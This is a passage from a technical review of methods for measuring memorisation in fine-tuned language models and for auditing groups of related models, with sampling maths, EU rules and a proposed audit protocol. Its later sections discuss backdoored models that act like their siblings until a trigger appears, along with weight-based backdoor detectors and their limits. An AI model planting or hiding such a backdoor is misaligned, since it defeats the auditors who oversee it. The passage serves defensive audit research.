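Dai and colleagues got a more realistic estimate of the benefit by changing the training instead of patching at test time. They added a penalty that pulls the middle-layer activations for the starting entity towards those of a later layer, using one fixed pair of layers for each model. Two-step accuracy rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, but only by about 2 percentage points for two Llama models. Moving information between layers seems to help, but all four models still got more than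 four fifths of the questions wrong.

### Memorisation that accuracy hides

A model can also memorise too much while its ordinary test score barely changes. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B after three and ten passes of fine-tuning on mathematics problems with worked solutions. On a standard test of school mathematics, the model scored 75.6 per cent after three passes and 76.4 per cent after ten.

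Their perplexity was very different. Perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) Σ ln pₜ )

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t of a reference solution with n tokens. The later model's perplexity on the test solutions was roughly 4.5 times as high. It still reached the right answers, but it gave a much lower probability to valid solutions that differed from its own.

The later model was also more sensitive to wording. Adding harmless openings such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" lowered average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the earlier model and by 4.0 for the later one.

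On six other mathematics and science tests, the average fell from 60.2 to 58.1 per cent. The largest drop, from 17.9 to 12.0 per cent, was on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Both scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, and some of the drop may reflect answers in the wrong format. Without that test, the average fell from 68.6 to 67.4 per cent. The loss of general ability is therefore small, at least in this comparison of one model at two points in training.

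Grouping models by a behavioural vector of right and wrong answers could easily put these two models together. Perplexity on unseen solutions and accuracy on reworded questions would separate them better. Neither measure establishes that a model can't combine facts, but both take few resources and can help researchers choose models for closer testing.

### Memorisation profiles that follow the family

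An investigator could try to find models that memorise without understanding by recording which layers each model uses to recite its training text. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) recorded this for 20 base models from six series whose training data is public. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

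They then disabled one attention head at a time, replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and measured how much the recited text changed. They averaged the importance of the heads in each layer to get a profile of the whole model.

Profiles within a series were very similar, with a similarity of about 0.9 between the different sizes of Pythia. The three generations of OLMo also resembled one another, while models from different series were less alike. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, was the least similar to the rest.

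Pythia models of different sizes share no weights, so their similar memorisation profiles must come from their common design and training data. A fine-tuned model starts with its base's weights, so its profile would probably be at least as close to its base's as the Pythia models' profiles are to each other. Grouping models by their raw memorisation profiles is therefore likely to put the descendants of one base together, along with separately trained models from the same series, whether or not they can use what they have learned. Chen, Han and Miyao tested no fine-tuned models, so this is an inference from their results.

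The profile also depends on the text. For each model, the researchers listed the most important fifth of the heads for each kind of text. On average, the lists for two kinds of text shared 14 to 52 per cent of their heads, depending on the model, compared with about 11 per cent for random lists. If one model recites code and another recites legal prose, their profiles may differ for that reason alone.

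### What to subtract

A network that has learned nothing can still appear to have memorised something. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish a model's activations on memorised texts from its activations on paraphrases. They tested the probe each time on a text left out of the probe's training, so it could not succeed just by recognising that text.

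Two passages can differ in many ways besides whether the model has memorised them. The researchers therefore trained a second probe to distinguish between two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised, and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's. The difference is supposed to reflect memorisation alone.

This signature averaged 0.323 across the layers of Pythia-70M and 0.188 across the layers of an untrained copy with random weights. The untrained copy can't have memorised anything, so its score must come from the texts and the structure of the network.

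Rupa and Andy's example from the MIT software licence suggests one cause. The original begins "Permission is hereby granted", whereas both paraphrases withhold permission. Comparing the paraphrases with each other can't remove a difference that separates the original from both.

In the untrained copy, the signature was strongest in the first of the six layers, at 0.327, and fell to −0.042 in the last. In the trained model, it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer and was still 0.241 in the last. An investigator should therefore subtract the control layer by layer, because subtracting one average from another would hide most of this contrast. The test used only seven memorised texts, so the exact values may not hold for other material.

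For a fine-tuned model, the base model is a better control than a random network because it has the same structure and much the same general knowledge but lacks the fine-tuning. If a probe on the base model can already separate the fine-tuning texts from their paraphrases, fine-tuning did not create that difference. Subtracting the base model's values, as in a difference vector, removes that difference and most of the family pattern.

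The remaining signal may still not reflect the fault. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, the signature in that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model recited the texts almost as readily as before. The signature is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can use what it recites.

### A signature shared by most fine-tuned models

Comparing a model with its base also gives the most useful information for identifying which texts the model learned from. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned ten models on three text collections and recorded how each model's token scores differed from its base's. They trained a classifier on these records to detect whether a text was in the fine-tuning data.

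The classifier had an AUC of 0.908 on new models and new datasets. Its AUC was higher, at 0.936 to 0.972, on three models with designs quite different from the transformers it was trained on. Scrambling the features that compared a model with its base hurt the classifier's performance more than scrambling those that described either model alone.

The classifier found only 37.5 per cent of the training texts for transformers when limited to wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unseen texts. It also did worse when the base model had probably already been trained on the text, with an AUC of 0.781 for Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia articles.

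The signature transfers so well between models that it can't be specific to shallow memorisation. Models that can apply their training data probably have it too. It could still help an investigator who doesn't know what a model was trained on. The classifier can pick out likely training documents from a list of candidates, and the investigator can then write two-step questions about those. This requires full token scores from both the fine-tuned model and its base model.

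### A proposal for grouping by shallow memorisation

An investigator could combine these methods to group models by how they fail to use what they know. The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately, but it appears that no one has published an experiment on the whole sequence.

1. Choose fine-tuned models that share one base and whose weights are available.
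2. Choose facts that each model learned in fine-tuning, matched across models for subject, type of relation and difficulty. Alternatively, inject the same new facts into a copy of every model.
3. Measure recall with single-fact questions and use with two-step questions, with the same rules for written reasoning throughout.
4. Apply self-patching to the two-step questions that a model gets wrong. Record the average gain for each source layer and each target layer.
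5. Subtract a profile made in the same way from a suitable reference version of the base.
6. Cluster the resulting profiles, and use a permutation test and the other usual measures to check the groups.
7. Test whether members of a group also fail alike on reasoning tasks that played no part in forming it.

#### Scoring use separately from recall

A low score on two-step questions can simply mean that the model never learned the facts. The investigator should therefore calculate the use score only from questions for which the model can recall both facts. Three invented models show the difference this makes:

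| Model | Recall of single facts | Questions with both facts recalled | Two-step accuracy, all questions | Two-step accuracy where both facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 98% | 60% | 61% |
| B | 99% | 98% | 12% | 12% |
| C | 40% | 16% | 10% | 63% |

B and C look almost equally bad when scored on all questions, but only B is a shallow memoriser. C needs to learn more of the facts. The last column assumes that a model never answers correctly by luck when it lacks one of the facts.

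The investigator should also ask the base model two-step questions about facts it knows from pretraining. If the base model fails these too, the fine-tuned model may have inherited a general weakness in combining facts rather than acquired it during fine-tuning.

#### Choosing the facts and the reference

Testing a model on facts from its own training data measures directly whether it memorised them without understanding, but the investigator has to know that data, which isn't disclosed for most public models. Injecting new facts makes the models easier to compare, but it measures how well each model absorbs new knowledge, which is slightly different. A model could absorb new facts poorly even if it understood everything it learned in its original fine-tuning.

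The reference in step 5 depends on this choice. An untouched base model hasn't memorised the injected facts, and Dai and colleagues found that patching rarely helps before a model has memorised a fact. The base's profile would therefore be close to zero everywhere, and subtracting it would change almost nothing. A better reference is a copy of the base with the same facts injected under the same settings. For a model's own training facts, the nearest equivalent is the base's profile on similar facts it learned in pretraining.

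#### Making the patching profile fair

To avoid best-case figures, the investigator could choose the most useful layer pairs on half of the questions and measure their effect on the other half. As a control, the investigator should also put activations from unrelated questions through the same pairs and subtract any gain they produce.

Probes and gradients would take less compute than patching, but they may be less reliable for locating memorisation. Dankers and Titov confined memorisation to two known layers, then tried to find those layers with different methods. Replacing or retraining layers nearly always identified a correct layer first, whereas probes and gradients did so slightly more than 60 per cent of the time.

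#### When the grouping would be worth its cost

Patching all the layer pairs of a 28-layer model on 500 questions takes up to 392,000 runs, while asking the questions takes 500. Anyone who only wants to know which models are shallow memorisers can stop after step 3. The first three steps also work for rented models, because they need only the models' text output.

The later steps make sense for models that have already failed. They might show that some failures respond to patches from late layers and others to no patch. The first group would be good candidates for the modified training described above, while the second might need different data. A shared profile could then help researchers choose a remedy, which a list of failed questions can't do.

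The held-out tasks in step 7 test whether the groups are meaningful. They could include reworded questions, questions that reverse a fact, and problems that combine three facts. A model's group should predict its scores on these tasks better than its original two-step score or the name of its fine-tuning dataset does. The check should also hold out whole datasets, as Rane did. If the groups fail these comparisons, the layer profiles add nothing useful to the two-step test, which is much easier to run.

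## Auditing a group through some of its members

A cluster audit tests some members of a group of similar models and applies the findings to the rest. If a full security review takes 20 hours of expert time, reviewing all 200 of the organisation's models would take 4,000 hours, or about two years' work for one person. Reviewing ten would take that person five weeks.

### What grouping adds

Testing fewer models saves effort with or without grouping. Grouping helps if the fault is concentrated in a group that the organisation can identify. Suppose five of the 200 models have the backdoor, and all five are among the 40 that appear to descend from the defective base. Ten models chosen at random from the 200 have a 23 per cent chance of including a faulty one, compared with 78 per cent if the ten are chosen at random from the 40.

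An auditor who finds one carrier can check its close relatives next, because they are likely to share many of its failures. But provenance tests miss some real descendants, so some of the other 160 models may also be carriers.

### Ranking, estimating and clearing

An organisation can use the results in three ways, and they need different amounts of evidence.

Ranking models for inspection requires the weakest assumption, which is that the fault is more common among models that resemble one known to have it than among the others. A poor ranking wastes some of the inspectors' time, but they still reach every model if they keep going.

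An auditor can estimate how common a fault is only if the tested models represent the untested ones in known proportions. Suppose 20 of the 200 models look unusual. An auditor tests ten of those and finds two faulty, then tests nine of the 180 ordinary models and finds none. The raw rate is 2 out of 19, or 10.5 per cent. But the auditor tested half of the unusual models and only a twentieth of the ordinary ones, so the better estimate is four faulty models among the 20 and none among the 180, or 2 per cent overall. An auditor who picked models by suspicion without recording the proportions could not make this correction.

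Clearing untested models needs the most evidence, because it is a claim about each of them. An estimate that 2.5 per cent of the models are faulty may be exactly right and still leave five faulty models in service that nobody can identify. To clear the rest of a group, the auditor has to show that its members almost never differ in whether they have the fault.

### How many models a random sample needs

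If K of N models are faulty, the probability that n random tests miss all of them is

C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 200 models, five of them faulty, ten tests miss all five with probability

(190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.77.

The organisation would have to test 90 models for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty model. This assumes that the test recognises every faulty model. If it recognises only 80 per cent of them, the number rises to 112.

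Ten clean results are also weak evidence of how common the fault is. If 50 of the 200 models were faulty, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor can conclude only that the rate is probably below about a quarter.

Within the group of 40, the number of tests depends heavily on whether most members share the fault or only one has it:

| Faulty models among the 40 | Chance that five tests find one | Tests needed for a 95 per cent chance |
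|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 5 |
| 5 | 51% | 18 |
| 2 | 24% | 31 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 38 |

Testing a few members of a group is enough to find a fault that came from the base model and survived in half of its descendants. Finding a fault that one developer added in one fine-tune requires testing nearly the whole group. Auditing only a few members is therefore reasonable for inherited faults but very weak for faults specific to one member, and the auditor often doesn't know in advance which kind to expect.

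### Why further relatives add less information

These figures apply when the auditor picks individual models at random. Picking a few groups and testing several members of each gives less information about the whole collection, because members of a group tend to give the same result.

Let σ² be the variance of one result, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two members of the same group. If every member either has the fault or lacks it together with the rest of its group, ρ is 1. If members of a group are no more alike than any other two models, it is 0. The average of m results from one group has the variance

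(mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) / m² = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is known in survey statistics as the design effect. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the number of independently chosen models that would be equally informative. For 40 tests, ten in each of four groups, the results are:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 21 |
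| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |

When ρ is 0.5, the tests within one group are worth at most two independent tests, however many members the auditor examines. Spreading the same 40 tests over 20 groups, two in each, would be worth about 27 independent tests.

An auditor can clear a whole group by testing a sample of its members only if ρ is high, because otherwise one member's result doesn't apply to the others. But when ρ is high, 40 tests in four groups provide little more evidence than four tests, so an auditor who treats the members as interchangeable can't also count every test as separate evidence.

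For a rare fault, ρ may be low even when all the models that have it are related. Suppose the 200 models form five groups of 40, and all five faulty models are in one group. The correlation between two members of a group is then only about 0.08, because 35 of the 40 models in the affected group do not have the fault. If the auditor tests one member of that group and finds it clean, the auditor learns almost nothing about the other 39, because their fault rate is 12.8 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the whole group.

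The value of ρ has to come from tests for the fault itself. Chang and colleagues' correlations between failure profiles can't replace ρ, because each correlation compares two models across thousands of prompts, while ρ compares many models on a single fault.

### Central and unusual members

An auditor who can run only one test per group may choose to test the most central member, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. This is a sensible way to learn what most of the group does, but it works poorly for finding members that behave differently.

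Suppose a group contains 40 medical models. Developers trained all of them on journal abstracts, and trained one also on a forum full of dangerous dosing advice. If the forum changed that model's answers, the model is probably at the edge of the group. An auditor who picks one model at random has a 1 in 40 chance of testing it, while an auditor who always picks the central member would never test it.

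Also testing members at the edge of the group improves the odds of finding a fault, but only if the fault changes the model's vector. A model may also be at the edge for harmless reasons, such as pruning, an unusual system prompt or a different chat format.

### Faults that leave a model close to its siblings

A backdoored model can answer exactly like its siblings until its trigger appears. But fine-tuning had to change some weights to add the backdoor, so Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues look for traces of it in the weights (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, 2026).

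The researchers describe each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer. The five are the update's largest singular value, its overall size, the largest singular value's share of the total, how evenly the singular values are spread, and the kurtosis of the update's entries. A simple classifier uses these numbers to separate backdoored adapters from clean ones. For each of three base models (from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families), the researchers used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to set up the classifier, which then made no errors on another 50 of each.

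This is a strong result for a method that doesn't run the model or require knowledge of the trigger. But the true miss rate could still be 5.8 per cent, because a method with that rate would find all 50 backdoored adapters about one time in 20. The test adapters also came from the same datasets and had the same two kinds of backdoor as those used to set up the classifier, which may have made them easier to recognise, as in Rane's experiments. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector.

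Grouping alone would not have found these faults. In the same work, the researchers averaged the five statistics over all the layers of each of 2,104 adapters and compared the results. The average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same base model and −0.154 between adapters for different base models, so the base model had a larger effect than the backdoor. A clustering algorithm would probably sort these adapters mainly by base model, putting clean and backdoored ones together.

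Within one base model, the classifier succeeds because it has labelled examples of both kinds and can learn which combination of the 20 numbers matters. That combination differs between bases. The most informative statistic was kurtosis for Llama, the largest singular value's share for Qwen and the evenness of the spread for Gemma. An organisation would therefore need a new labelled collection for every base it uses, and the method doesn't work on rented models.

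### Predicting untested models from tested ones

Several recent methods use results from tested models to predict how another model will perform. They mostly predict average scores, and a method that predicts averages well may still miss a rare fault.

#### Scores from the family tree

In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used lineage to predict scores on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models. Their simpler method predicts a model's result on each question by averaging the results of its parents, children and other close relatives. A second method learns a vector for each model and each question, and predicts a correct answer when the two match well. It also penalizes the squared distance between the vectors of directly related models, which keeps them close unless the data supports separating them.

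The main test covered models derived from Qwen2.5-7B, with 18 held out. Predicted scores correlated with actual scores at 0.719 for the second method and 0.367 for plain averaging. Averaging did best on multi-step reasoning (0.612) and much worse on instruction-following (0.175). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following far more than they change specialised knowledge or complex reasoning. If so, related models will probably predict each other's safety behaviour poorly too.

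Eighteen models are too few for precise figures. If we treat them as independent, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.38 to 0.89 for the better method and −0.12 to 0.71 for averaging. On a more varied set with 200 test models, the gap between the methods was much smaller, with 0.579 for the better method and 0.523 for averaging.

#### Scores from a few answers

An auditor can estimate a new model's benchmark score from its answers to a few questions, without knowing its family tree. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, start with models whose answers and benchmark scores are already on file. They give the new model a few of the benchmark's questions, use the answers to place all the models on a data kernel map, and fit a linear regression that predicts full benchmark score from map position. In testing, they always left out the new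 model's entire family.

The table compares this with simply using the model's score on the few questions it answered. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

| Questions answered | Medical exam, own score | Medical exam, map | Mathematics, own score | Mathematics, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9 | 11.7 | 35.3 | 14.7 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

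The map helps most when the model has answered very few questions, but part of that advantage comes from knowing how models usually score. On the medical exam, always predicting the other models' average score gave an error of 13.1 points, only slightly worse than using the map with one question. With 64 mathematics questions, the model's own score on them was a much more accurate estimate than the map's.

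The theory behind the method assumes that nearby models have similar scores. For two models f and f′, with scores y and y′ and map positions ψ and ψ′,

|y − y′| ≤ γ‖ψ − ψ′‖

for some fixed γ. This is plausible for an average over hundreds of questions. As with LLM DNA, though, two models can be very close even if only one has a backdoor.

Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, extend the method to models that answered different questions by comparing their answers to similar questions. This is useful for real records, which may have little overlap. In one public store of evaluation results, 59 per cent of model pairs had no benchmark in common. The extended method can also predict a model's score on a benchmark that the model has never taken. With all the available reference models, its average error was 7.0 points on one set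 of benchmarks and 10.4 on another. Errors of this size would hide a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand, since such a fault changes the average score by at most 0.1 points.

#### Yes-or-no properties

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model has a particular property. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, predict this directly by training a classifier on the map positions of models whose status is known. They tried to identify adapters trained on political text, chat systems with a hidden instruction to favour natural remedies and other traditional approaches, and systems with access to restricted company documents.

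The choice of prompts mattered in all three tasks. For restricted documents, ten prompts chosen because they separated the labelled models well brought the error close to zero. With about 20 prompts that separated the models poorly, the error was still above 10 per cent. According to the researchers' theory, more prompts help because they are less likely to all be useless. If 70 per cent of possible prompts reveal nothing about the property, the chance that ten random prompts are all useless is 0.7¹⁰, about 3 per cent.

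However, more prompts can't make up for too few labelled models. In one simulation, the answer depended on a combination of ten hidden features, with 1,024 combinations possible. With 100 labelled models, the classifier's accuracy stayed close to chance no matter how many prompts it used.

In the adapter and hidden-instruction tasks, half of the models had the property. The classifiers in the main comparison used 80 labelled models, so they typically had about 40 examples of each kind. An organisation with five faulty models among 200 would have at most five faulty examples to learn from. These experiments therefore support auditing for common, deliberately chosen properties, but they don't test rare faults.

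#### Kinds of failure

The closest attempt to predict specific failures is Saban's *FailureScope* (2026). It groups test questions by which of 18 models fail them, then predicts which groups a model left out of the grouping will fail. A model fails a group if it gets more than half of the questions wrong. Predictions copied from the most similar model's failures had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. This shows that similar models share broad weaknesses, but not whether they share a failure that occurs once in a thousand prompts.

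### When rules accept another model's evaluation

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a limited form of this reasoning for the most capable models. The code is voluntary and helps providers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities.

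Providers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess such models. According to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this isn't required if the model is already proven comparably safe or if the provider can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first exception requires a provider to show that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code. The comparison depends on benchmark performance and on characteristics such as architecture. In practice, providers usually have enough information only about their own models. Providers are also exempt from publishing a summary of the safety report for a model that meets the "similarly safe or safer" criteria, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's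 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A provider can rely on another model's evaluation, but it has to justify doing so for each model by comparing that model with a specific reference model; belonging to the same cluster would not be enough. The benchmark comparison would not reveal a backdoor. It makes most sense for dangers that grow with ability, since a model no more capable than the reference is unlikely to add much risk of that kind.

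The rules probably don't apply to most organisations that run fine-tuned models. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to them, according to a document published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### A protocol for a cluster audit

The following protocol combines these findings. It is a proposal, and its value for any particular fault would have to be tested.

1. Define the fault, and choose a measure tied to it. For insecure code, this could be how often each model writes it on a fixed set of coding tasks. Group the models by that measure, and record their lineage separately.
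2. Run a cheap test for the fault on every member of every group, including models that look typical.
3. Fully test every model that the cheap test flags. From each group, also test the central member, some members at the edge and some chosen at random.
4. Estimate how common the fault is from the random choices, or weight the other results by each model's chance of selection.
5. After finding a faulty model, test its parent, siblings and descendants, along with any model trained on text that it generated.
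6. Measure the method's error rates on models that played no part in forming the groups or setting the cut-offs.
7. Record for each model whether it had the full test or only the cheap one. Don't mark a model as cleared because of its group.

The screening test in step 2 can be useful even if it is fairly inaccurate. Suppose it detects 60 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. If five of 200 models are faulty, it has a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one, provided that its misses are independent. Fully testing ten models chosen at random would have a 23 per cent chance of finding one. The screening test would flag about 13 models on average, three of them faulty, which is few enough to test fully. About two faulty models would remain among the other 187, and fully testing 20 of those at random would have only a 20 per cent chance of finding one.

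The full test should also cover different kinds of input. Saban found that 50 questions spread over all the known kinds of failure ranked a model's weaknesses much better than 50 random questions (rank correlation of 0.81 versus 0.34). With 100 questions, balancing them across benchmarks worked about as well.

The held-out models in step 6 should include whole datasets and families that the method has not seen. The auditor should report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, each with the number of models behind it, rather than overall accuracy, because calling all 200 models sound would be 97.5 per cent accurate and miss every fault. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, the auditor needs at least 59 known faulty models and must detect all of them. Most organisations have fewer, so they would need a shared test collection or faulty models made for the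 purpose and kept isolated.
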